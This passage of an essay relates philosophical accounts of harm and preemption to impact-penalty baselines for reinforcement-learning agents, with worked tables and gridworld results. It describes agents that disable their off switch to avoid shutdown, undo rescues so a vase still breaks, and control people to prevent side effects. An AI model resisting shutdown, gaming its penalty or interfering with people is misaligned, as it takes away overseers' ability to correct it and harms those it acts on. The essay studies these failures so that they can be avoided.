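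Yet this penalty would still give the agent a reason to keep the world from changing. Unruh holds that someone whose well-being drops from 100 to 1 after drinking a potion suffers the same harm whether or not it would have dropped to 1 naturally. That is plausible as a claim about the victim, but a penalty based on it would treat losses the agent caused the same as losses nature caused. Unruh's defense succeeds by leaving responsibility to a separate account. An impact penalty needs that account too, because it is the agent who is penalized.

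### Counting only what the act causes

Like Unruh, Zhou defends the temporal comparison as an account of suffering harm, and *What it means to suffer harm* describes it as the most unpopular such account. *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou 2024) links the event to the suffering: an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off than she was before. This handles Slow Decline, since the disease causes the decline. In the sushi restaurant, an agent penalized only for changes it causes has no reason to stop the diner.

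Immerman discusses a similar view and rejects it because of a case he calls Near Accident. As you cross a road, a driver who isn't looking heads straight for you. I shove you clear, and you fall and skin your knee. The push causes you to be worse off than you were a moment earlier, when you were happy and carefree. So it comes out as a harm, although it saved your life. With made-up welfare levels of 10 before the push, 9 with a skinned knee and 0 after the crash, the penalties are:

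| | Push | Stand by |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state penalty | $\beta$ | $10\beta$ |
| Penalty on worsening that the agent causes | $\beta$ | 0 |

The second row applies if standing by does not cause the crash. With the plain starting-state penalty, the agent pushes you to safety. With the repaired penalty, it lets the car hit you unless the rescue earns more than $\beta$ in task reward. The repair stops the agent from taking the diner's sushi, but it also removes the incentive that the plain penalty gave it to save you.

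Zhou's answer to this verdict is that Immerman is asking about harm all things considered, whereas Zhou's account concerns being worse off in some respect, and the push did harm your knee. Zhou adds that it is easy to build an account of overall harm from harms in particular respects. An agent needs a measure of overall harm, though, and the most direct way of building one doesn't help here. Compared with the moment before the push, your knee is worse, and being alive is no improvement because you were alive then too. The rescue counts in the push's favor only if the outcome is compared with the crash that would otherwise have happened.

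Zhou takes no position on the correct theory of causation, relying on common-sense judgments about causes and assuming that simple counterfactual theories are false. A designer has to choose a rule that a machine can compute. The easiest one is to say that an agent causes whatever would not have happened after a noop, and that is a simple counterfactual theory. With $W_0$ for welfare at the start, $W_{\text{noop}}$ for welfare had the agent done nothing and $W$ for actual welfare, one could write the penalty as

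$$\beta \cdot \max\big(0,\ \min(W_0, W_{\text{noop}}) - W\big)$$

The agent then incurs a penalty only if someone ends up worse off than before and also worse off than if it had done nothing. Pushing you out of the way and treating the patient in Slow Decline both incur a penalty of 0. But so does warming Bob's room, since he is no worse off than before. The designer also loses the advantage of the temporal account, because the formula contains a prediction of what would have happened otherwise.

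### Clinginess

Alexander Turner, the first author of *Conservative Agency*, encountered interference in an earlier impact measure called whitelisting, which penalizes every kind of change not on a permitted list. The agent avoids certain effects itself and also tries to stop other people from having them, a problem he called *clinginess*. One reader of *worrying about the vase whitelisting* called this the most damning of the method's failures. The reader argued that adding a safeguard to an AI that already has the right aims should not spoil those aims, and that this one would give the AI a reason to reduce the impact of everything in the universe.

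Suppose that a robot leaves a vase in a hallway and a child later breaks it. If the robot is penalized for the broken vase, it has a reason to control the child. Excluding the effects of other people's choices from the penalty removes that reason. But a robot that wants to get rid of the vase can then leave it in the hallway on purpose and wait for the child to break it, without a penalty.

Turner concluded that these two faults trade off against each other, and came to doubt that any concise rule could remove both without difficult value judgments about which kinds of influence on people are acceptable. For example, a robot that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase and a robot whose action merely precedes someone's decision to break one both act through a human choice.

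Immerman's test for external factors does not solve the problem either. The diner's meal is external to the agent because it would have happened anyway. The child's accident is not external, because she would have had nothing to break if the robot had put the vase elsewhere. In this respect it resembles the second illness that a treatment brings on. The robot is therefore penalized for the accident and has a reason to prevent it. It could move the vase or lock the child in her room, and its choice depends on how much each action adds to the rest of the penalty.

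## Does an inaction baseline share the faults of the counterfactual account?

An agent with an initial inaction baseline has no reason to take the diner's sushi, because the diner would have eaten it even if the agent had done nothing. The counterfactual comparative account treats outside causes the same way. The account's best-known weakness is preemption, where a bad act prevents something as bad or worse. Whether the baseline shares this weakness depends on who or what would have caused the prevented outcome.

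### Doing otherwise and doing nothing

Hanna (2016), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, condenses a case devised by the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Bobby Knight gets angry with a philosopher called Phil and chokes him. Without the anger management techniques he has been learning, Knight would have dismembered Phil. On the counterfactual comparative account, the choking did not harm Phil, because the alternative was worse. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, imagines Phil protesting that he would have been much better off if Knight had left him in peace. The worse-than-nothing account makes that comparison, so it counts the choking as a harm.

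An initial inaction baseline gives the same result. Suppose that Phil's welfare is 10 if Knight leaves him alone, 6 if Knight chokes him and 1 if Knight dismembers him. If the baseline is doing nothing, the penalty is $4\beta$ for choking and $9\beta$ for dismembering. If the baseline is what Knight would otherwise have done, which is dismember Phil, the penalty for choking is 0.

The difference matters even more for a trained agent. Hanna quotes Ben Bradley's objection that, on the counterfactual account, a man could make his painful acts beneficial by becoming a lunatic who would otherwise do much worse. Training shapes an agent's whole policy, including its second choices. If the penalty depended on those second choices, an agent could lower it by having terrible ones. It cannot lower a penalty measured against an initial inaction baseline in this way, because its policy does not affect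 what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start.

Comparing with inaction also avoids the opposite mistake. Immerman cheers up a sad friend with kind words, but would otherwise have invited her to a meal, which would have cheered her up more. On the counterfactual comparative account, the kind words harmed her, though they helped her compared with doing nothing.

Hanna repairs the counterfactual account differently. For a free act, he compares the outcome with the closest possible world in which the person does not freely perform an act of that type. The person's most fundamental intention determines the type. Knight fundamentally intends to hurt Phil, so the comparison is with Knight not trying to hurt him. Immerman replies with a Knight who believes that hitting people with a baseball bat improves them. If this Knight had not meant to hurt Phil, he would have hit him with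 the bat to help him, which would have been worse for Phil than the choking. A noop is much easier to use as a baseline because it requires no theory of what the agent intends.

### Nothing to this person and nothing at all

The worse-than-nothing account compares what happens to a person with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing to them at the time of the act, whereas the initial inaction baseline assumes the agent has done nothing since the start. Suppose a robot guards a warehouse all night and keeps thieves out, then at dawn crushes Bob's crate while taking a shortcut. The crate would be intact if the robot had left it alone at that moment, so on the worse-than-nothing account the robot harmed Bob. But if the robot had done nothing all night, thieves would have taken the crate, so under the initial inaction baseline its earlier protection of the crate reduces the penalty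 for Bob's loss to 0.

Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, object to Immerman's account with cases in which someone does two things at once. Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song, and the pain is greater than the pleasure. Alexander would have kicked Brian even if he hadn't sung. Brian would have been better off if Alexander had done nothing to him, so the worse-than-nothing account implies that the singing harms Brian. In another case, Alexandra kicks Brianna less hard and sings her a nicer song, and the pleasure is greater than the pain, so the account implies that the kick does not harm Brianna. Johansson and Risberg find both verdicts absurd. The counterfactual comparative account avoids them because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the song alone or without the kick alone.

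They consider retreating to a claim about someone's *total effect* on another person, but find it much less interesting, because the debate is about which single events harm people. An initial inaction penalty does measure a total effect, however. Suppose that the hard kick lowers welfare by 5 and the nice song raises it by 3, and that the figures for Alexandra are 3 and 5. A penalty on decreases in welfare is then:

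| | Neither | Song only | Kick only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 0 | 0 | $5\beta$ | $2\beta$ |
| Alexandra | 0 | 0 | $3\beta$ | 0 |

The absurd verdict about Alexander's song does not create a bad incentive, because the song lowers his penalty. The verdict about Alexandra's kick does, because an agent that would gain from kicking can avoid the penalty by also singing. The deviation measure is partly responsible, because it offsets the pain with the pleasure. Relative reachability does not let a gain elsewhere cancel a loss.

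### Damage that is coming anyway

An inaction baseline replaces "what the agent would otherwise have done" with "nothing", which doesn't help when somebody else would have done the damage. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob ends up without clubs whether Alice steals them or leaves him alone, so on both accounts she has not harmed him, except perhaps by depriving him of the clubs for that moment. In Immerman's own example, two rival gangsters have orders to kill a politician, Paul, and one kills him knowing that the other would have done it anyway. Immerman admits that his account seems to imply that the killer did not harm Paul.

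To get a prediction about agents, suppose an agent's run lasts 20 steps and Eve will take Bob's clubs at step 10. The deviation after each step is 1 if Bob's possession of them differs from the baseline, and 0 otherwise.

| What the agent does | Initial inaction, all changes | Initial inaction, decreases only | Starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | $11\beta$ |
| Takes the clubs at step 1 | $9\beta$ | $9\beta$ | $20\beta$ |
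| Takes the clubs at step 9 | $\beta$ | $\beta$ | $12\beta$ |
| Stops Eve at step 10 | $11\beta$ | 0 | 0 |

The initial inaction baseline penalizes the agent only for how much earlier it acts than Eve would. If the damage is due at step $k$ and the agent does it at step $j$, the penalty is $\beta d (k - j)$, where $d$ is the deviation per step. An agent that wants the clubs therefore does best to wait until Eve is about to take them. With a starting-state baseline, the penalty for stealing at step 9 is also only $\beta$ more than for doing nothing, but the agent can avoid the whole penalty by stopping Eve. With an inaction penalty on all changes, stopping her has the largest penalty in the table.

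The result also depends on the agent's forecast. If Eve comes with probability $p$, the expected penalty for stealing at step 9 is $\beta(1 + 11(1-p))$, which is $\beta$ if she is certain to come and $12\beta$ if she is certain not to. An agent that overestimates the danger to other people's property will therefore expect too small a penalty for damaging it. If Alice and Eve are both agents with this penalty, and each expects the other to steal, the penalty each expects for stealing first is a twelfth of what it would be if neither expected the other to steal.

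As an open problem for the stepwise inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. A noop at any point leads to a crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The example also applies to the initial inaction baseline if the car is already moving when the agent begins, as in a case from Lindner and colleagues where an agent takes over the wheel from a human.

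Relative reachability adds no penalty for the spilled coffee. In the baseline, the car has crashed, so the agent can no longer reach any state in which the car is intact and its seats are clean. A permanent coffee stain rules out the same states, so it adds no further loss. If the penalty instead covers all changes, the agent has an incentive to spill the coffee, because staining the seats brings the car slightly closer to the wreck in the baseline and so lowers the penalty.

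### Is it a harm to do what would have happened anyway?

Defenders of counterfactual accounts often accept that Alice did not harm Bob overall. Immerman supports his verdict about the gangsters by comparing them with a rescuer. He imagines saving a pedestrian from being killed by a drunk driver by pulling her out of the way, which dislocates her shoulder. He would not have harmed her overall, even if he had pushed her so roughly that she broke both legs. If the push had sent her into the path of another car and killed her, he would have neither harmed nor benefited her. Paul's killing has the same structure, so Immerman finds it hard to see how one death could be a harm and the other not.

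He also argues that killing someone who is about to die anyway does not harm them if it makes their death slightly less painful. It would be strange, then, if killing them in exactly the way they were about to die harmed them a great deal.

Hanna distinguishes overall harm from *pro tanto* harm, which is harm in some respect. In a case from Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. On Hanna's view, the heart attack harms Batman in some respects, for example by causing him pain, but it harms him overall only if it is the more painful death. Bradley grants that if Batman knew he was about to die either way, he probably would not and should not care which of the two killed him.

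These replies are persuasive about the victim's interests, since Bob has no reason to mind whether he loses his clubs to Alice or, a moment later, to Eve. But a designer can rely on them only if the damage is inevitable. Immerman stipulates that the gangster *knows* his rival will kill Paul, whereas an agent has only a prediction. Immerman also argues that even if the gangster could warn the police, killing Paul would not be a harm, because not warning them merely fails to benefit Paul. Likewise, an inaction penalty on decreases is 0 for warning the police and close to 0 for killing Paul just before the rival does, so the task reward largely determines which the agent does.

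Another reply, which Hanna takes from the philosopher Neil Feit, suggests that an event is also harmful in some respect if it belongs to a group of events that together harm someone. Immerman says something similar about two gangsters who kill a witness together, one by drugging him and the other by stabbing him. The witness would have died more painfully if only one had acted, but he would have lived if neither had, so the two acts together harmed him. Immerman leaves open how to divide the harm between them. *Plural harm* gives general reasons to doubt that such groups can solve the preemption problem satisfactorily.

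As a baseline, this would compare Alice's theft with a world in which neither she nor Eve steals, which raises Alice's penalty at step 9 from $\beta$ to $12\beta$. But the designer then has to decide which outside events to remove from the baseline. If the drunk driver's approach is removed, the pedestrian walks on unhurt in the baseline, and the rescuer incurs a penalty for the pedestrian's dislocated shoulder.

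Klocksiem defends the counterfactual account in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) partly by arguing that what would have happened otherwise depends on the context in which someone asks. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* argues that the counterfactual account fails because it applies one criterion to every act, when only some alternatives are relevant to the question a situation raises. If that is right, a noop baseline seems to have the same flaw. A driver could let go of the wheel, but that alternative is hardly relevant to whether the driver was careless with the coffee.

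### Putting the vase back

Comparing with inaction can also give an agent a reason to cause damage. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where a vase on a conveyor belt breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, an episode lasts 20 steps, and there is no penalty for moving. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off and then stay put. The agent offsets if it takes the vase off, collects the points and then puts the vase back on the belt so that it breaks.

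An agent without any impact penalty scored 0.98 on the hidden performance measure, where 1 is the desired behavior and 0 is offsetting. All the agents with a starting-state baseline also did well, and so did those with a stepwise inaction baseline. Under the initial inaction baseline, the outcome depended on the deviation measure:

| Deviation measure | Undiscounted | Discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | kept the vase off | put it back |
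| Relative reachability, decreases only | kept the vase off | put it back |
| Relative reachability, all changes | put it back | put it back |
| Attainable utility, decreases only | not tested | kept it off some of the time |
| Attainable utility, all changes | not tested | put it back |

The mixed result for attainable utility surprised Krakovna and colleagues, who think that the agent's value estimates probably failed to converge.

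We can see why the agent benefits from putting the vase back by replacing the dish in the previous section's small sushi world with a vase, and the eaten dish with a broken vase. The vase starts on the first square of the belt, moves to the second and then breaks. The agent can take it off at step 1 and put it back only on the second square. In the baseline, the vase is broken from step 2 onwards. The agent can reach only one of the four states once the vase is broken, but three while it is off the belt.

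If the penalty covers all changes, those two extra states make the deviation $2/4 = 0.5$ on each of the 19 steps from step 2 to step 20, so the total penalty for keeping the vase safe is $9.5\beta$. If the agent puts the vase back at step 2, the deviation is 0.5 on that step. The vase then breaks at step 3, and there is no further penalty because the world matches the baseline.

| Total over 20 steps | Keep the vase off | Put it back |
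|---|---|---|
| All changes, undiscounted | $50 - 9.5\beta$ | $50 - 0.5\beta$ |
| Decreases only, discount 0.99 | $50 - 0.0995\beta$ | $50 - 0.0075\beta$ |
| Decreases only, undiscounted | 50 | 50 |

In the first two rows, putting the vase back is better at every positive $\beta$. The designer cannot fix this by adjusting the weight, since a small $\beta$ makes the agent break the vase after saving it and a very large one makes the agent leave it on the belt. This fits the real experiment, where none of the eight weights improved the scores of 0.

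The second row has a penalty, even though a safe vase is not a loss, because a discounted measure also counts how long it takes to reach a state. With the vase off the belt, the agent needs two steps to reach the state in which it is broken, whereas in the baseline the vase is already broken. Without discounting, no state is lost, because the agent can still break the vase at any time, so it has no incentive to put the vase back on the belt.

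Krakovna and colleagues therefore count undiscounted relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline among the best combinations. That holds for the version that counts only decreases, but agents using it disabled the off switch in the test described earlier. Undiscounted unreachability also avoided offsetting, but failed in the world with the box. None of the eight deviation measures they combined with this baseline did well in all four worlds.

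### Is offsetting a preemption case?

Offsetting resembles preemption, because the agent breaks a vase that would have broken if the agent had never acted. The cases differ because Eve is still on her way when Alice steals the clubs, whereas the vase is already safe when the agent puts it back, and would stay safe if the agent did nothing more. Putting it back therefore harms the vase's owner on the worse-than-nothing account. It also does so on the counterfactual comparative account, if the agent would otherwise have left the vase where it was. Neither account excuses the act on grounds of preemption, because nothing else threatens the vase by then.

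Taking back a benefit is excused only if the whole episode is compared with inaction. In a case Immerman discusses, Batman gives Robin a set of golf clubs, and the Joker then persuades Batman to take them back. Immerman thinks that intuitions conflict here. Batman's actions as a whole do not harm Robin, because they leave him no worse off than if Batman had done nothing, but the act of taking back the clubs does harm him when considered alone. An initial inaction penalty always compares the whole episode with inaction, even when the agent is deciding only on its next step.

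The objection from preemption does not predict offsetting if we judge each act separately. It does if we treat the whole episode as a single act, since the agent has then only done damage that would have happened anyway. Even so, the incentives differ, because Alice's theft incurs almost no penalty, while the agent gains by putting the vase back. Saving the vase moved the world away from the baseline, so the agent incurs a penalty for every step on which the vase survives.

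Undoing one's own effects can also be good. In Immerman's example, he poisons your drink, changes his mind and knocks the glass out of your hand, injuring you slightly. Knocking the glass away benefits you despite the injury. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should then close it so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase inside. They argue that offsetting is desirable when it undoes something that was only a means to the task, such as opening the door, and undesirable when it undoes what the task was for, such as saving the vase. The initial inaction baseline rewards both, because both bring the world closer to how it would have been without the agent.

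Lindner and colleagues also discuss a remedy from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that keeps the incentive to offset but rewards the agent in every state where the task is complete. In the small vase world with a penalty on all changes, keeping the vase off incurs a penalty of $0.5\beta$ per step, so a larger reward per step would protect it. They list three drawbacks. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other side effects of staying in those states. Some tasks have no clear point of completion. An agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

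### When every action looks large

Many real environments are chaotic, so a small disturbance eventually changes nearly everything. Lindner and colleagues point out that the world after any action will then look very different from the inaction baseline. The agent will either do nothing or, if the designer lowers the weight on the impact penalty, act with too little restraint.

The inequality for choosing between two actions explains this. Suppose every action other than a noop leads to about the same large deviation $D$. When the agent compares two such actions, $D$ cancels out, so it picks the one with the higher task reward. It chooses an action with task reward $r$ over a noop only if $r > \beta D$. So a large $\beta$ stops it from acting at all, and a small one barely affects which action it takes.

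The robot from the first section earned 0.9 for going through the vase and 0.7 for going around it. Suppose that in a chaotic world the deviation is 0.95 through the vase and 0.90 around it. The robot prefers going around to going through only if $0.05\beta > 0.2$, so $\beta$ must be above 4. But it prefers going around to staying put only if $0.7 - 0.9\beta$ is positive, so $\beta$ must be below about 0.78, and therefore no weight makes it go around the vase. It goes through the vase if $\beta$ is below about 0.95 and stays put if $\beta$ is higher.

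Lindner and colleagues say this problem matters most for typical actions, such as moving, which an agent needs for many tasks. If only an unusual action such as firing a weapon has unpredictable consequences, a large penalty for it does little damage. They also expect the problem to grow as agents get better at predicting consequences. An agent that cannot foresee how its footsteps change next month's weather incurs no penalty for them. Making agents worse at prediction would therefore reduce the penalty, but it would defeat the purpose of avoiding side effects.

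One partial remedy, which Lindner and colleagues take from Armstrong and Levinstein, is to describe the world in coarse terms. An agent that forecasts demand for an online shop doesn't need a model of every customer. But some coarse features, such as the weather in a particular place, are sensitive to small changes, and a capable agent might switch to a more detailed description to make better predictions. Lindner and colleagues think the real difficulty is that a deviation measure does not separate harmful changes from neutral ones. Changing the weather by walking about usually doesn't matter, but causing a hurricane would.

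Philosophers face a mild form of the problem when they define "doing nothing." Immerman notes that breathing in a shared room slightly depletes the oxygen, so almost everything a person does affects others. He leaves open whether "doing nothing" to someone should mean doing virtually nothing or neither harming nor benefiting them. Either definition would be hard for a designer to use, because a chaotic environment may offer no action with virtually no effect, and the second definition requires a measure of harm, which the penalty was supposed to replace.

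Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most standard cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been. Chaos is one possible cause, since "had the event not occurred" may cover many slightly different alternatives with very different outcomes. An impact penalty would avoid this problem by using a probability for each outcome, but the agent would then have to estimate those probabilities.

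Measuring welfare instead of physical change doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose an agent's walk across town indirectly changes the luck of a million strangers. Each has an even chance of a welfare of 9 or 11 if the agent walks, and independently the same chance if it stays still. The walk changes nobody's prospects. But on average, a quarter of the strangers would have had 11 and get 9, so by the formula from Richens and colleagues the expected harm is $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$ per person, or 500,000 in total. If the agent compares average welfare instead, the harm is 0. But it would then also find no harm in the risky drug described earlier, which killed some patients but saved more.

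## What changes when the comparison with inaction is renewed at every step?

The agent that rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt was compared with a baseline in which the vase stayed broken for the rest of the episode. The stepwise inaction baseline replaces only the agent's last action with a noop, so once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the vase is off the belt in the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the agent then incurs the penalty for a change only once, on the step that earns the reward, so it has no later penalty to offset.

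### Looking past the next step

A comparison that stops at the next state misses delayed damage. In the small vase world from the previous section, suppose the penalty is undiscounted relative reachability on all changes. If the agent takes the vase off at step 1, it can still reach three of the four states, and it could reach the same three after a noop, so the deviation is 0. If it puts the vase back at step 2, the deviation is again 0 for the same reason. The vase then breaks at step 3, but by then it would also break after a noop, so the agent destroys the vase without any penalty.

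Inaction rollouts fix this by following both states into the future. For each state $x$ whose reachability matters (or each auxiliary goal), Krakovna and colleagues replace the value $V_x$ of the current state with a weighted average over the rollout:

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state after $k$ further noops, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a permanent effect that begins 10 steps ahead gets about 90% of full weight, and one that begins 100 steps ahead gets about 37%.

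In the vase world, a vase off the belt stays there in the rollout, and three states are reachable. A vase on the second square breaks one step later, and then only one state is reachable. Taking the vase off the belt therefore has a deviation of $0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.495$, and so does putting it back.

| Total over 20 steps | Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 |
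| Take it off and keep it off | $50 - 0.495\beta$ | $50 - 9.5\beta$ |
| Take it off and put it back | $50 - 0.99\beta$ | $50 - 0.5\beta$ |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent does best to save the vase and keep it safe at any weight below about 101.

Turner and colleagues use a simpler rollout that compares the two futures at a single later time step. This is easier to compute but ignores anything that happens after that step. To show why some rollout is necessary, they describe an agent that people will switch off unless it disables the off switch within its first two steps. Suppose its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. If it disables the switch immediately, the goal has a value of $1/(1-0.996) = 250$. If it waits one step, the value is 249, because an agent pursuing that goal would disable the switch on the second step.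 The deviation is only 1, although continuing to do nothing would lead to shutdown. If the comparison is made after several noops, the values are 250 and 0.

### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds. In Options, an agent can push a crate irreversibly into a corner, and in Damage it can bump into a person pacing up and down. Correction contains the off switch, and Offset contains the vase on the belt. In Interference, a pallet moves towards a person, and the agent should not block it. The agent earns 1 for completing the task, and a hidden score subtracts 2 if it causes the side effect.

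The experiments used 30 randomly drawn auxiliary goals and a penalty weight of 0.67. A tabular Q-learning agent, listed in the table below as the agent without rollouts, first learned how well it could pursue each goal. It moved randomly for 4,000 episodes and mostly followed its best estimates for another 2,000. The agent without a penalty was also an ordinary Q-learner. The other agents used perfect models to plan nine steps ahead, and all of them except the relative reachability agent reused the values the first agent had learned. The agent without a penalty pushed the crate into the corner and bumped into the person. Every agent with a penalty avoided both, so only the other three worlds distinguish the penalty designs.

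| Penalty | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | failed | passed | passed |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction, rollouts, all changes | passed | passed | passed |
| The same without rollouts | failed | passed | passed |
| The same with decreases only | failed | passed | passed |
| Attainable utility, initial inaction | passed | failed | passed |
| Attainable utility, starting state | failed | passed | failed |
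| Relative reachability, initial inaction, decreases only | failed | failed | passed |

The starting-state agent stopped the pallet and the initial inaction agents put the vase back, as in the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues. Whether an agent disabled the off switch depended more on the other design choices. With the single auxiliary goal above, and the penalty divided by the value of that goal after a noop, the penalty for disabling the switch is $0.67 \times 1/249 \approx 0.003$ without rollouts and $0.67 \times 250/249 \approx 0.67$ with them. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which removes all auxiliary value and adds another penalty of 0.67. That leaves 0.33 of the reward, enough to justify disabling the switch without rollouts but not with them.

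The starting-state result conflicts with that of Krakovna and colleagues, whose starting-state agents left the switch alone. The weights may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights up to 300 and kept the best, whereas Turner and colleagues report that their starting-state agent left the switch alone only at weights above 1. The two scales are not directly comparable, though.

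Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it has a stepwise baseline and penalizes all changes, but they did not run that combination. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the attainable utility penalty to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. A single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to complete its task and avoid many side effects. This version used no rollouts, so its success is little evidence about delayed effects. None of the five gridworlds requires the agent to create a danger on the way to its goal and then remove it.

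### One act at a time

Like the worse-than-nothing account, the stepwise baseline treats the agent's earlier actions as background. This fixes the problem in the warehouse example, where a robot guarded Bob's crate all night and crushed it at dawn. The robot now incurs the full penalty, because the crate would have survived if the robot had done nothing at dawn.

The same separation of acts causes a problem when the agent created the danger. In the poisoned drink case, Immerman counts knocking the glass out of your hand as a benefit because it preempts the actions of his former self. The worse-than-nothing account gives the right verdict on both acts. Suppose your welfare is 10 if nothing happens, 0 if you drink the poison and 9 if he knocks the glass away, and the penalty compares predicted final welfare.

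| | Stepwise, all changes | Stepwise, decreases only | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison the drink and stand by | $10\beta$ | $10\beta$ | $10\beta$ |
| Poison the drink and knock it away | $19\beta$ | $10\beta$ | $\beta$ |

An agent with a stepwise penalty on decreases gains nothing from saving you, so it won't do so if that would even slightly reduce its task reward. If the penalty covers all changes instead, the agent has a strong reason to let you drink. Only a penalty measured against the initial inaction baseline rewards the agent for saving you.

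We can see why by writing $W(s)$ for someone's eventual welfare if the agent does nothing from state $s$ on. In a world without chance events, a noop leaves $W$ unchanged, so the stepwise penalty at step $t$ compares $W(s_{t-1})$ with $W(s_t)$. Over $T$ steps, the total deviation satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\; W(s_{t-1}) - W(s_t)\big) \;\ge\; W(s_0) - W(s_T)$$

The right side is the harm that the whole episode does compared with never acting. So if the rollouts are complete, the agent cannot do net harm without incurring a penalty at least as large. But the left side can never go down, so later repairs do not reduce it.

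A designer could credit improvements by removing the $\max$. The intermediate terms then cancel, so the two sides become equal and the total is again a comparison with inaction since the start. The poisoner would get credit for knocking the glass away, but an agent could also save one vase and later break another without a net penalty.

### The red light and the open door

Many ordinary tasks involve dangerous intermediate steps. Krakovna has described a car that must drive along a straight road to a destination. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps moving at a constant speed if the agent does nothing. There is a red light ahead, with a pedestrian crossing. She gave no numbers, so suppose that the reward for arriving is 10, the penalty for the predicted accident is 6, and braking and setting off again reduces the reward by 1.

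| Baseline | Run the light | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | $10 - 6 = 4$ | $10 - 6 - 1 = 3$ |
| Initial inaction | $10 - 6 = 4$ | $10 - 1 = 9$ |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty of 6 when it accelerates, because the rollout from that moment ends in the accident. At the light, a noop would also hit the pedestrian, so the collision adds no further penalty and the agent runs the light. With the initial inaction baseline, the car would still be parked and the pedestrian unhurt, so the agent can avoid the penalty by braking.

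With a larger accident penalty of 60, the stepwise agent's total is −50 for running the light and −51 for braking, so it stays parked and gets 0. It doesn't make the safe trip at any penalty, whereas the initial inaction agent makes it in both cases.

The example of the front door that the agent opens to go shopping has the same structure. The rollout includes the wind knocking over the vase, so the agent incurs the penalty when it opens the door. Lindner and colleagues note that the penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door. The agent therefore leaves it open if closing it takes any time. Both the car and door examples are hypothetical.

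The problem arises partly because the rollout assumes the agent will do nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues criticize this assumption with the example of an agent that can jump but cannot plan its landing. They suggest using other rollout policies, such as the agent's current policy. In the red-light example, an agent that intends to brake would then incur no penalty for accelerating. It would get 9, while an agent that intends to run the light would get 4.

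But if the agent's rollout follows its policy while the baseline rollout still consists of noops, the agent can be penalized more than once for the same effect. Suppose its policy is to break a vase on the third step. The broken vase appears in the rollout from each of the first three actions but not in the baseline, so the agent incurs the penalty three times. The penalty for an action also depends on the agent's later actions, which change as training updates its policy.

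### Harms that take several acts

Judging acts one at a time seems to invite a different mistake, since several acts may do harm together even if none does alone. Neil Feit's idea of a group of events that together harm someone goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. Under the condition given in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (2018), a plurality of events harms a person if and only if it is the smallest plurality such that, if none of its events had occurred, the person would have been better off. Requiring the smallest plurality excludes irrelevant events, such as a passer-by's sneeze.

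Suppose a robot pours two doses of weedkiller into a pond, and either dose would kill Bob's fish, which are worth 10 to him. On the counterfactual comparative account, neither dose harms Bob, because the other would have killed the fish anyway. On Feit's account, the two doses together harm him. A stepwise penalty with full rollouts gives the first dose a deviation of 10, because the rollout does not include the second. The second dose adds 0. If it takes both doses to kill the fish, the first has a deviation of 0 and the second has 10. The total is 10 either way, so a single agent cannot avoid the penalty by dividing the harm into small acts.

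Whether the agent is penalised for a delayed harm depends on how far ahead the rollouts go. If the weedkiller takes 20 steps to kill the fish and the agent compares acting with not acting only nine steps ahead, the fish are still alive in both futures when it pours the dose. By the time their death is within nine steps, it is also part of the baseline, so the agent never incurs a penalty.

The penalty also fails when different agents do the damage. Suppose two robots each pour a fatal dose at the same moment, and each correctly predicts what the other will do. The fish would die even if one robot chose the noop, so neither incurs a penalty. If the fish die only when both robots pour, either robot's noop would save them, so each incurs $10\beta$. If a hundred robots each pour a small dose and sixty doses are enough to kill the fish, no single robot's noop would save them, so the total penalty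 is 0.

A designer who controls all the robots could follow Feit's idea and compare the result with all of them standing idle, but would then have to decide how much of the deviation of 10 to assign to each. An equal split gives each of the hundred robots a penalty of only $0.1\beta$, which a small task reward for pouring would outweigh. If each robot instead incurs the full $10\beta$, each has a strong reason to stop, but the total penalty is a hundred times the harm.

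### Paying to limit one's own options

Stuart Armstrong found another problem, which he at first attributed to the stepwise baseline. In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button, and its auxiliary goal is to press a red one. Each step towards or away from the red button changes how easily the robot could press it, so a route that passes nearby incurs large penalties. The robot does better if it first blocks itself from moving south for a while, because it then cannot reach the red button quickly from anywhere on its route.

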